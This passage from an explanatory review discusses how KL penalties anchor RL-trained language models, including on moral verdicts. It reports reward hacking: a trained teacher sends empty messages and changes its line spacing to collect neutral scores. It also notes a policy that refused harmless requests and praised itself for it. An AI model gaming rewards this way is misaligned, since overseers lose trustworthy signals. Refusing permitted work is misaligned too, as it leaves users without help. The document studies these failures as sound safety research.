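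The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a workable strength. Either the teacher found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They then built a network that cannot exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and trained teachers with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Its empty messages led to empty replies from the student, which the scoring model gave a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. With 10 nats, the teacher could not stay silent reliably, but it used most of its budget to make silence more likely. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher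 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time.

Most of the divergence occurred in the first few messages. It is unusual for a teacher to ignore a student by sending an empty message, but after several in a row, the reference policy predicts another. The policy in the theorem's proof also diverges a lot from the reference at the switch and very little afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues also compare the teacher with the people whose text trained Mixtral. A policy that always does what the reference does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of 10 nats from the reference. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher who repeatedly does not reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. The comparison is rough because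 the 10-nat teacher was silent only some of the time, but it is consistent with the coin example.

### Total divergence and divergence per token

Developers often quote divergence per token, which can make a large change look small. Cohen and colleagues retrained their teachers on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were still about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The 20-nat teacher in long conversations had the same average divergence per token as the 10-nat teacher in short ones, but produced empty messages much more often. The researchers conclude that developers should think in terms of total divergence.

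A reversed moral verdict likewise adds little to the average divergence per token in a long reply. If a model reverses its verdict on selling organs and explains itself in 500 tokens, the reversal adds 4.5 nats in total but only 0.009 per token. Once the first sentence calls the sale permissible, the reference policy would probably also go on to give reasons for that verdict, so the rest of the explanation adds little divergence. Training also normally produces a low average per token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, reports almost no divergence at most token positions even without a KL penalty.

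In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader suggested penalizing divergence in summaries of the output as well as in its tokens. A strange policy's output might look normal token by token but odd when summarized. For moral training, the summary could be the verdict alone, so that the penalty would measure a reversed verdict separately from the hundreds of tokens of wording around it. The reader acknowledged that someone would have to test whether odd behaviour produces improbable summaries.

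### Whether real references are open-minded

The theorem concerns a learner that nobody can build, and the experiment tested only some steps of the theorem's argument. The experiment showed that a language model gives simple, unusual behaviour enough probability for an optimizer to amplify, but not that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues point out that silence, though simple, was not simple because it maximized the reward. The experiment also didn't compare familiar conversations with unprecedented ones, so it doesn't show that novelty makes it easier to depart from the reference policy.

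Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an ideal of careful, open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry developers whose systems become more careful and open-minded. That is reasonable, but existing networks can have the opposite problem of too little uncertainty. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained reference policies for robot-control tasks on examples from experts. The references' uncertainty fell almost to zero far from the examples, where they had the least information. The KL penalty then pulled the new policy towards poor guesses and made training unstable. Using a type of reference whose uncertainty grows with distance from the examples fixed the problem.

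Language models may show similar overconfidence about moral dilemmas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes results on the Moral Machine, a study of whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models agreed closely with people's overall preferences, but gave nearly deterministic answers where people's responses were more graded. If a reference is that confident about a new dilemma, the penalty will make its verdict hard to change, even if it is little better than a guess.

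### Why not another measure of distance?

The theorem concerns KL divergence, but Cohen and colleagues find that replacing it with total variation distance would be much worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected utility, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted policy.

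Suppose the trusted people would never recommend a certain act, and the reference matches them by giving it zero probability, but a flawed reward scores it highest. With a limit of 0.1 on total variation distance, the optimal policy can recommend the act 10 percent of the time. Any finite limit on KL divergence rules it out completely. If an imperfect reference instead gave the recommendation a probability of one in a million, raising it to 10 percent would add about 1.06 nats of KL divergence. This is a good defence of KL divergence as a measure, and it suggests the problem is the imperfect reference, which gives some probability to acts that the trusted people would rule out.

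### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a different reference, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which aims to keep unlikely events unlikely when a machine imitates a person. The imitator keeps a set of models of the trusted person that remain plausible given the evidence. It assigns each possible action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

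Suppose three plausible models predict a careful person's verdict on an unfamiliar dilemma:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Permissible" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Asks for help | – | – | – | 0.70 |

On a familiar dilemma, the models would nearly agree, so the imitator would seldom ask. The imitator asks when it is unsure what people would say, so it wouldn't ask just because they disagree. If all three models predicted an even split between two answers, the lowest probability for each answer would be 0.5, leaving no probability for asking.

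Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do." The guarantee holds if the true description of the trusted person is in the plausible set, because the imitator then never gives an action more probability than that person would. Any policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. By choosing how many models to keep, the developer can bring the probability that the true description stays in the set as close to 1 as desired. The chance of asking also shrinks over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over an unlimited future is finite.

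Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues think that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the group may leave out an important possibility. They also note that any policy kept close to human behaviour may fall short of what a superhuman system could achieve.

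*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that a computer can run. It draws an answer from one of several models at random and is likely to accept it only if enough of the other models also assign it a high probability. It abstains after rejecting R answers in a row. The developer assumes that s of the models are safe, without knowing which. The chance of an unsafe answer is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

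If the developer assumes that two of the three models in the table are safe and allows three attempts, the method abstains only about 4 percent of the time, so it is less cautious than the imitator that asks. It would probably work better on short verdicts than on paragraphs, because even harmless models may give very different probabilities to the same long text. It does not protect against moral errors that all the models share, and models trained on much the same writing probably share many.

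In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) take another approach, which needs no imitation. Their agent maximizes reward, and its actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a very large loss, −L, is possible. In familiar situations, experience makes the loss seem unlikely. In a novel one, the agent can't rule it out, so its expected reward drops and a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimization will never cause a simple event before a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the event's description, and the agent is again impossible to compute exactly.

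Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent treats good and bad novelty alike. This is a serious drawback for moral judgment. An agent that had always followed a common view would hand control to its mentors before being the first to question that view, and would then be only as willing to question it as they were.

In the LessWrong discussion, one reader defended imitation by suggesting that if past rewards still apply in a new situation, normal behaviour probably does too. Another replied that rewards may apply more widely than behaviour, since people can sensibly reward curing malaria even if they would never have taken the steps involved. In moral training, a principle such as "don't deceive people for profit" may apply to a new kind of fraud better than a record of past verdicts does. If so, the moral reward could be a better guide than the reference policy in some novel cases, where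 a strong anchor would be a mistake. Neither reader offered evidence, and the answer may well vary between moral questions.

### What counts as a novel moral case

Researchers define novelty in different ways. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) treats a situation as unfamiliar if it is far from everything in the agent's experience, and has the agent ask a mentor for help in such situations. This requires a measure of distance, which is hard to choose for moral cases. For example, two stories about borrowing a car can be very different morally even if their text differs only in one word that shows whether the owner agreed.

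The theorem uses a much broader definition, in which an event is unprecedented if it is the first to meet some rule. The first dilemma about a person named Zebedee would count, and so would the ten-thousandth dilemma of any kind, though neither is morally new. This makes the theorem more worrying in one respect, because a policy could start behaving differently after a simple event with no moral significance, and a developer who tested only morally unusual cases would miss the change.

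Tests of moral training usually involve a narrower kind of novelty. An and Du call their test dilemmas out-of-distribution, but both the training and the test cases come from one dataset of 680 ambiguous scenarios, so the dilemmas are new to the model but not a new kind of problem. MoralExceptQA, a collection described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, is perhaps closer to what people mean by a hard new case. Its questions are about when breaking a familiar rule might be acceptable. A model predicted people's judgments on these cases better when prompted to reason step by step than with ordinary prompting.

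A case is best called morally novel, for anchoring purposes, if the right verdict depends on a consideration, or a combination of considerations, that the reference policy's training data gives little guidance about. One example might be whether a person can consent today to their employer running a digital copy of them after they die. The data covers consent, work and death at length, but rarely covers how they bear on one another in such a case. A dilemma can be rare without being novel. Selling a dead relative's organs may come up once in 10,000 prompts, but people have written about it for decades.

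Some steps of Cohen and colleagues' argument carry over to rare and novel moral cases more easily than others. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, and this matters for moral verdicts just as it does for other outputs. Wherever the reference leaves some probability on a verdict that trusted people would reject, the policy can also make that verdict much more likely with only a small increase in KL divergence. High-scoring behaviour can be simple in moral training too. Liu and colleagues' policy refused harmless requests and praised itself for refusing, a pattern that can be described in one sentence.

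Waiting for a new event is the part of the argument that carries over least well to models trained on separate moral questions with a fixed β. It requires an agent that plans over a long history and has a KL budget it can save for later, and these models have neither. They could still learn a habit that appears only in unfamiliar cases, but that would be an accident of generalization, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely it is. The concern is greater for models that act through many steps with a single budget for the whole task.

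### Measuring drift on chosen dilemmas

Averages over ordinary prompts miss rare cases, so a developer can measure drift on a separate set of prompts chosen for the purpose. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, use this measure to select training data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They define drift as the average KL divergence over the chosen prompts, with the original model as the first argument, and set a limit on it. Their method estimates how each candidate example would change the model, then selects examples that improve performance on the target task without changing the model much on the chosen prompts.

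They also derive a bound that makes the budget easier to interpret. If the average drift is D nats, the probability of any set of undesirable answers rises by at most √(D/2) on average over the chosen prompts. With D = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. On a small set of prompts, the drift can be more informative than the bound. If the organ question is one of 100 dilemmas, reversing its verdict would add 0.045 nats to the average drift, so a budget of 0.02 would rule it out. If it is one of 10,000 otherwise ordinary prompts, the same reversal would use only about 2 percent of the budget.

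Because this measure puts the original model first in the divergence, it is less sensitive to new verdicts than the usual penalty. A developer who worries about new verdicts should also compute the divergence in the usual order.

In one experiment, Jung and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions while trying to preserve its truthfulness and its resistance to social bias. Their method reduced the truthfulness score by 0.038, compared with 0.062 to 0.083 for other ways of selecting data. But it improved medical accuracy by only 0.015, compared with 0.021 to 0.039 for the others. When they repeated a programming experiment on models of several sizes, the method reduced the measured KL drift by 31 to 60 percent relative to training on all the data. Other selection methods also produced less drift when combined with a KL penalty on the chosen prompts, but they generally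 performed somewhat worse on the target task.

None of these experiments measured moral verdicts. Jung and colleagues also warn that their analysis assumes small updates, which may not hold for reinforcement learning, and that measured drift can be lower than the true drift if the prompts leave out some behaviour. Such gaps matter most for novel cases, since a developer can include only dilemmas that someone has thought of. It may help to systematically vary considerations such as who consented, who profits and who can't object, and to keep some combinations out of training. If verdicts on those combinations drift much more than verdicts on familiar cases, the developer has reason to distrust the anchor on dilemmas nobody has written yet.

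## When the reference model's own morals are wrong

A KL penalty preserves a reference policy's moral mistakes along with its sound verdicts. Current models' mistakes are hard to list because the people listing them may share them, but past mistakes are easier to recognize. For example, many writers in 1700 accepted slavery, and a model trained only on their work would probably accept it too.

### Models of nine centuries

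In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built models of past centuries to study moral change. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English, and divided it by century. For each of the nine centuries, they continued pretraining two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on that century's text. They then taught all 18 models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 had judged free of opinions and of references to any period.

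To measure the models' values, the researchers took 1,868 questions from three existing sources, covering moral dilemmas, moral foundations and worldviews. They reworded these and generated similar ones, bringing the total to 5,104. In one question, a student who has missed an assignment can accept the situation or blame a family tragedy. A model's answers give it a score on each of 19 dimensions, such as avoiding deception and loyalty to one's group. The researchers compared two models by the cosine similarity of their lists of scores, which is 1 when the scores are in the same proportions.

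The historical models stand in for people in three tasks. In the first, following, an AI model learns from each century's preferences in turn and should end up close to that century's values. In the second, predicting, it scores higher the closer it is to the values of later centuries. In the third, co-evolving, the AI model and the stand-in for people influence each other. The stand-in learns from the AI model's answers as well as from the next century's model, and its score depends on how closely it keeps up with the historical sequence.

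### Continuing from the last model or restarting from the first

Qiu and colleagues compared training that continues from the previous century's result with training that restarts from the first model each time. Some runs used the current century's preferences, and others used preferences projected one or two centuries ahead. The table shows the scores, out of 8 for following and 45 for predicting:

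| Preferences | Starting model | Following, RLHF | Following, DPO | Predicting, RLHF | Predicting, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current century | Last | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Current century | First | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
| One century ahead | Last | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 |
| One century ahead | First | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 |
| Two centuries ahead | Last | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
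| Two centuries ahead | First | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

Restarting did better in five of the six comparisons with RLHF, while continuing did better in all six with DPO, though never by more than about 2 percent of the maximum score. The large RLHF differences are weak evidence about values, because repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and rounds without usable answers scored zero. The successful co-evolving runs scored between 36.5 and 39.0 out of 45, but the paper gives only one score per method, so the starting points can't be compared. Qiu and colleagues call all these results exploratory.

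*ProgressGym* is a test bed for moral change, but it doesn't test the KL penalty. It never varied the penalty's strength, and the reference model probably changed along with the starting model.

The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. On moral foundations, the historical models resembled one another closely across all nine centuries, so a model that never changed might follow them well. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but they acknowledge that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. Llama 3 had already been trained on modern text, and another modern model had cleaned the old books and put them into modern English. When the researchers asked the larger 13th-century model about God and the king, it replied, much like a modern encyclopedia, that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be God's appointee.

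Newer historical models avoid this problem by training from scratch. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including its own, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on no text from after 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of them continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A larger one, given a neutral opening, wrote a birth notice. The paper notes that the first prompt named the topic, so the sample shows that the prejudice can be elicited but doesn't measure how often it appears.

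If a developer used such a model as the reference while training on present-day moral feedback, the penalty would make the stereotype harder to train away, just as it would the period's condemnation of theft. It would also preserve the gaps in the written record. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people talk to Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on pre-1930 text. They warn that such conversations do not establish what people of the time believed. Few enslaved people could publish their views on slavery, so a model of 1700 would give those views far less probability than enslaved people's share of the population would suggest.

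### The cost of a rare verdict

The log-odds formula shows how much reward it takes to overcome such a reference. Suppose the reference gives a verdict a probability p. The verdict reaches one half when its log-odds are zero, so the reward must favour it over the alternative by

β · ln( (1 − p) / p ).

| Probability under the reference, p | Reward gap needed | With β = 0.05 | With β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
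| 0.1 | 2.2β | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.6β | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| 0.001 | 6.9β | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8β | 0.69 | 6.9 |
| 0 | No reward is enough | – | – |

A minority view therefore needs a larger reward gap the rarer it was in the reference. But the gap grows slowly, by 2.3β for each tenfold drop in probability, so a one-in-a-million view needs only three times the gap of a one-in-a-hundred view. With a weak penalty, a modest reward could bring the ideal policy to condemn slavery even if its reference almost never did.

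A bounded reward can be too small to correct the reference model. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the largest possible gap in scores is enough to bring a verdict that starts at a probability of one in a hundred past even odds. A verdict that starts at one in a million would need a gap of 1.38 to reach even odds, so scoring it 1 and the alternative 0 would raise its probability to only about 2 percent.

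In actual training, a rare verdict may also never be sampled, and so never be rewarded. A verdict with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. A low sampling temperature can make this worse. *ProgressGym* lists a default temperature of 0.2, which raises each token's probability to the fifth power before rescaling. At that temperature, a one-word verdict with a probability of 0.01 would appear about once in 10 billion samples.

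Cha and Cho (2025) call this the "sampling trap" in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. They also describe a "learning trap", in which the penalty on a missing behaviour becomes large enough to overwhelm any reward. This happens as p approaches zero, but the table suggests that the sampling trap is more serious for verdicts that are merely rare.

### Preference collapse

Even a reward that represents people's preferences perfectly can leave a minority view almost absent, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. With β = 1, the ideal policy's odds between two answers are the people's odds multiplied by the reference's. If 60 percent of people would now choose a verdict that the reference gives 1 percent of the time, the trained model would give it only 1.5 percent of the time. In the extreme case, which the paper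 calls preference collapse, the reference gives a view no probability and the trained model never gives it.

However, a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference gives every answer some probability, the ideal policy does too, so no view disappears entirely. Language models normally give every token some probability, so collapse in the strict sense shouldn't occur. But users would still hardly ever see a verdict with a probability of one in a million.

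Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is part of the cause, because longer texts are generally less probable. If so, the imbalance is weaker evidence about opinions, since a long reply can be very improbable even when the view it expresses is common.

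One remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, chosen so that the optimal policy reproduces the reward model's preferences. On OPT-1.3B this ruined the text. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. A modified version keeps the KL penalty for responses that are improbable under the reference and uses the new term only for the rest. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But a moral view that the reference almost never expresses would probably count as improbable text, so this remedy would help least where the reference is most one-sided.

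In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) blame the KL penalty for exaggerating the majority view among raters. If 80 percent of raters prefer an answer and the reference is neutral, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999 percent of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes this kind of collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports the second account, because the exaggeration shrinks as β grows.

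Slocum and colleagues are still right that a single setting does two jobs. Lowering β loosens the hold of the reference, but it also magnifies whatever majority exists in the feedback. Their method, soft preference learning, has one setting for variety and another for closeness to the reference. For the verdict that 60 percent of people choose and the reference gives 1 percent of the time, the ideal solutions are:

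| Method | Probability of the verdict |
|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 1.5% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 37% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 97% |
| Soft preference learning, variety 1, closeness 0.1 | 49% |
| Preference matching without a reference | 60% |

In tests on general chat with Mistral-7B, soft preference learning gave more varied answers than DPO with less loss of quality. It worked best at intermediate settings, and Slocum and colleagues suggest that exaggerating the majority preference somewhat helps when disagreement is only noise. On moral questions, noise and sincere dissent can look the same in the data. Matching people's preferences also would not correct a moral error that most of them share.

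### How far starting biases survive

Studies of social bias suggest how much of a starting model's outlook survives training. In Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues found that the gender biases of their trained models were very strongly correlated with those of the underlying language models. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods and judged the methods inadequate for reducing covert bias against African Americans. They also report that supervised fine-tuning before preference training "calcifies" a model's biases.

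The anchor can't be the whole explanation, because one of the three methods, ORPO, uses no reference policy. The preference data may have contained little that opposed covert bias.

RLHF can reduce a model's starting biases, but it can also overcorrect them. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that more RLHF reduced stereotyping in a model with 175 billion parameters, especially when the prompt asked it to avoid bias. In a separate test of racial discrimination between students, the model given such a prompt treated them equally after about 600 training steps, but began to discriminate against white students with further training.

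### Feedback between a model and its users

A model's moral mistakes may become harder to correct if its users adopt them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which a model learns from people's beliefs, influences those beliefs, and then learns from them again. In the mathematical version, N − 1 users and one AI model estimate an unknown number. Each user gathers evidence privately and also consults the model, which combines everyone's current beliefs. Users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so the group counts the same evidence repeatedly.

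Let λ₁ be the model's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the model, where a trust of 0.1 means treating the other's belief as a tenth as precise as stated. The researchers prove that the group almost surely fails to settle on the truth if (N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ exceeds 1, and almost surely succeeds otherwise. With 100 users, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for the group to fail. The researchers concede that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large user base doesn't guarantee lock-in.

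They also used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate both 100 people and the authority those people trusted. On four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the simulated people converged on views near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can operate in language, but the same model played the people and the authority, and the researchers had told the people how much to trust the authority.

They also measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages across 837,989 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat dataset. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three model updates they could study. Among the most active users, diversity declined further after updates on all six measures, but only two of those results were statistically significant. The researchers say they haven't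 ruled out other causes. The range of concepts people mention to a chatbot is also only an indirect sign of what they believe.

None of this work varied a KL penalty. In the mathematical version, a strong penalty might help by reducing how much the model learns from its users. If 100 users each trust the model at 0.2, keeping its trust in them to 0.05 or less prevents lock-in. But the theorem assumes the model keeps combining everyone's evidence. A model tied to a mistaken reference would keep repeating the mistake, and users who trusted it might adopt it.

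### The case for a conservative anchor

The same resistance protects good verdicts from a bad moral reward. Suppose a reference model assigns 99 percent probability to condemning the poisoning of a business rival and 99 percent to approving of slavery. Reversing either verdict requires a reward gap of more than 4.6β, so the penalty resists correcting the verdict on slavery as strongly as it resists corrupting the one on poisoning. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, the penalty likewise pulled models back from both good and bad changes.

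Faulty feedback affects the formula's result in the same way as sound feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how raters' state when they choose can systematically shift their judgment, and how that shift can enter the reward model and change the odds between responses despite a KL penalty.

Whether a strong anchor is wise depends on how often the reference model is wrong. Suppose it gives near-certain verdicts on 1,000 questions and 20 of them are mistaken. A fairly good judge favours reversing 90 percent of the mistaken verdicts and 5 percent of the sound ones. Training that followed the judge would correct 18 errors and introduce 49, so a strong anchor would be better. If 200 of the verdicts were mistaken, training would correct 180 errors and introduce 40, and a strong anchor would do much more harm than good.

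Nobody knows which case a current model resembles. A conservative can reply that the verdicts a reference gives with near certainty, such as those against murder, are mostly ones that people have examined for a long time. That is a good reason to be cautious about overturning them all at once, but a weaker reason to trust the reference on any particular question, because many past societies were also nearly unanimous in defending practices that almost everyone now condemns. Counting moral errors also ignores that some do far more damage than others.

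### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose a better reference. Cha and Cho tested a version of this idea outside morality by comparing aligning a small distilled model with aligning a larger model first and then distilling it. In a toy problem with eight clusters of points, the larger model covered more clusters, and starting from it gave higher rewards and more reliable results. Experiments with SmolLM2 language models of 135 and 360 million parameters had a similar outcome. The larger model also had more capacity during alignment, so the gain may not have come entirely from its role as the reference.

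A developer could also combine several references, an approach mentioned in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). If one reference gives a verdict a probability of one in a million and another gives it 0.1, averaging the probabilities gives 0.05. Raising the verdict's probability to one half would then require a reward gap of 2.9β instead of 13.8β. This helps only if at least one reference gives the neglected view a non-negligible probability, and models trained on much the same text may all give it very little.

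Weaker anchoring on contested questions would give the moral reward more influence there. Soft preference learning is a tested way to weaken the reference model's influence without exaggerating the majority view, but Slocum and colleagues used the same settings for every question. Hounie and colleagues tested separate limits for individual examples, but they did not limit KL divergence or study moral verdicts.

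The harder problem is deciding which questions are contested. A developer who relied on the reference model's own uncertainty would loosen the anchor where it is already weakest. If the reference gives a verdict a probability of 0.3, that verdict needs a reward advantage of only 0.85β over the alternative to reach one half. The anchor would stay at full strength on the reference's confident errors. A model trained on texts from 1700, for example, might have been confident that slavery was acceptable. Disagreement among people today is a better guide, but it would miss any error that nearly everyone still shares.

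Replacing the reference model on a schedule, after human review, would keep the anchor fixed between reviews and move it only when people had endorsed the changes. *ProgressGym* compared continuing with restarting, and experiments with reference resets in mathematical training tested replacement, but people did not review the new model's moral verdicts first in either case, so these experiments don't show how well review would work. Reviewers could compare the old and new models on a fixed set of cases and adopt the new reference only after further training had undone the changes they rejected.

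Review would protect against drift that people notice and dislike. It would work less well against the loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, because reviewers who had used the model for years might have absorbed its mistakes. A developer could partly address this by including reviewers who rarely use the model and asking for reasons as well as verdicts.
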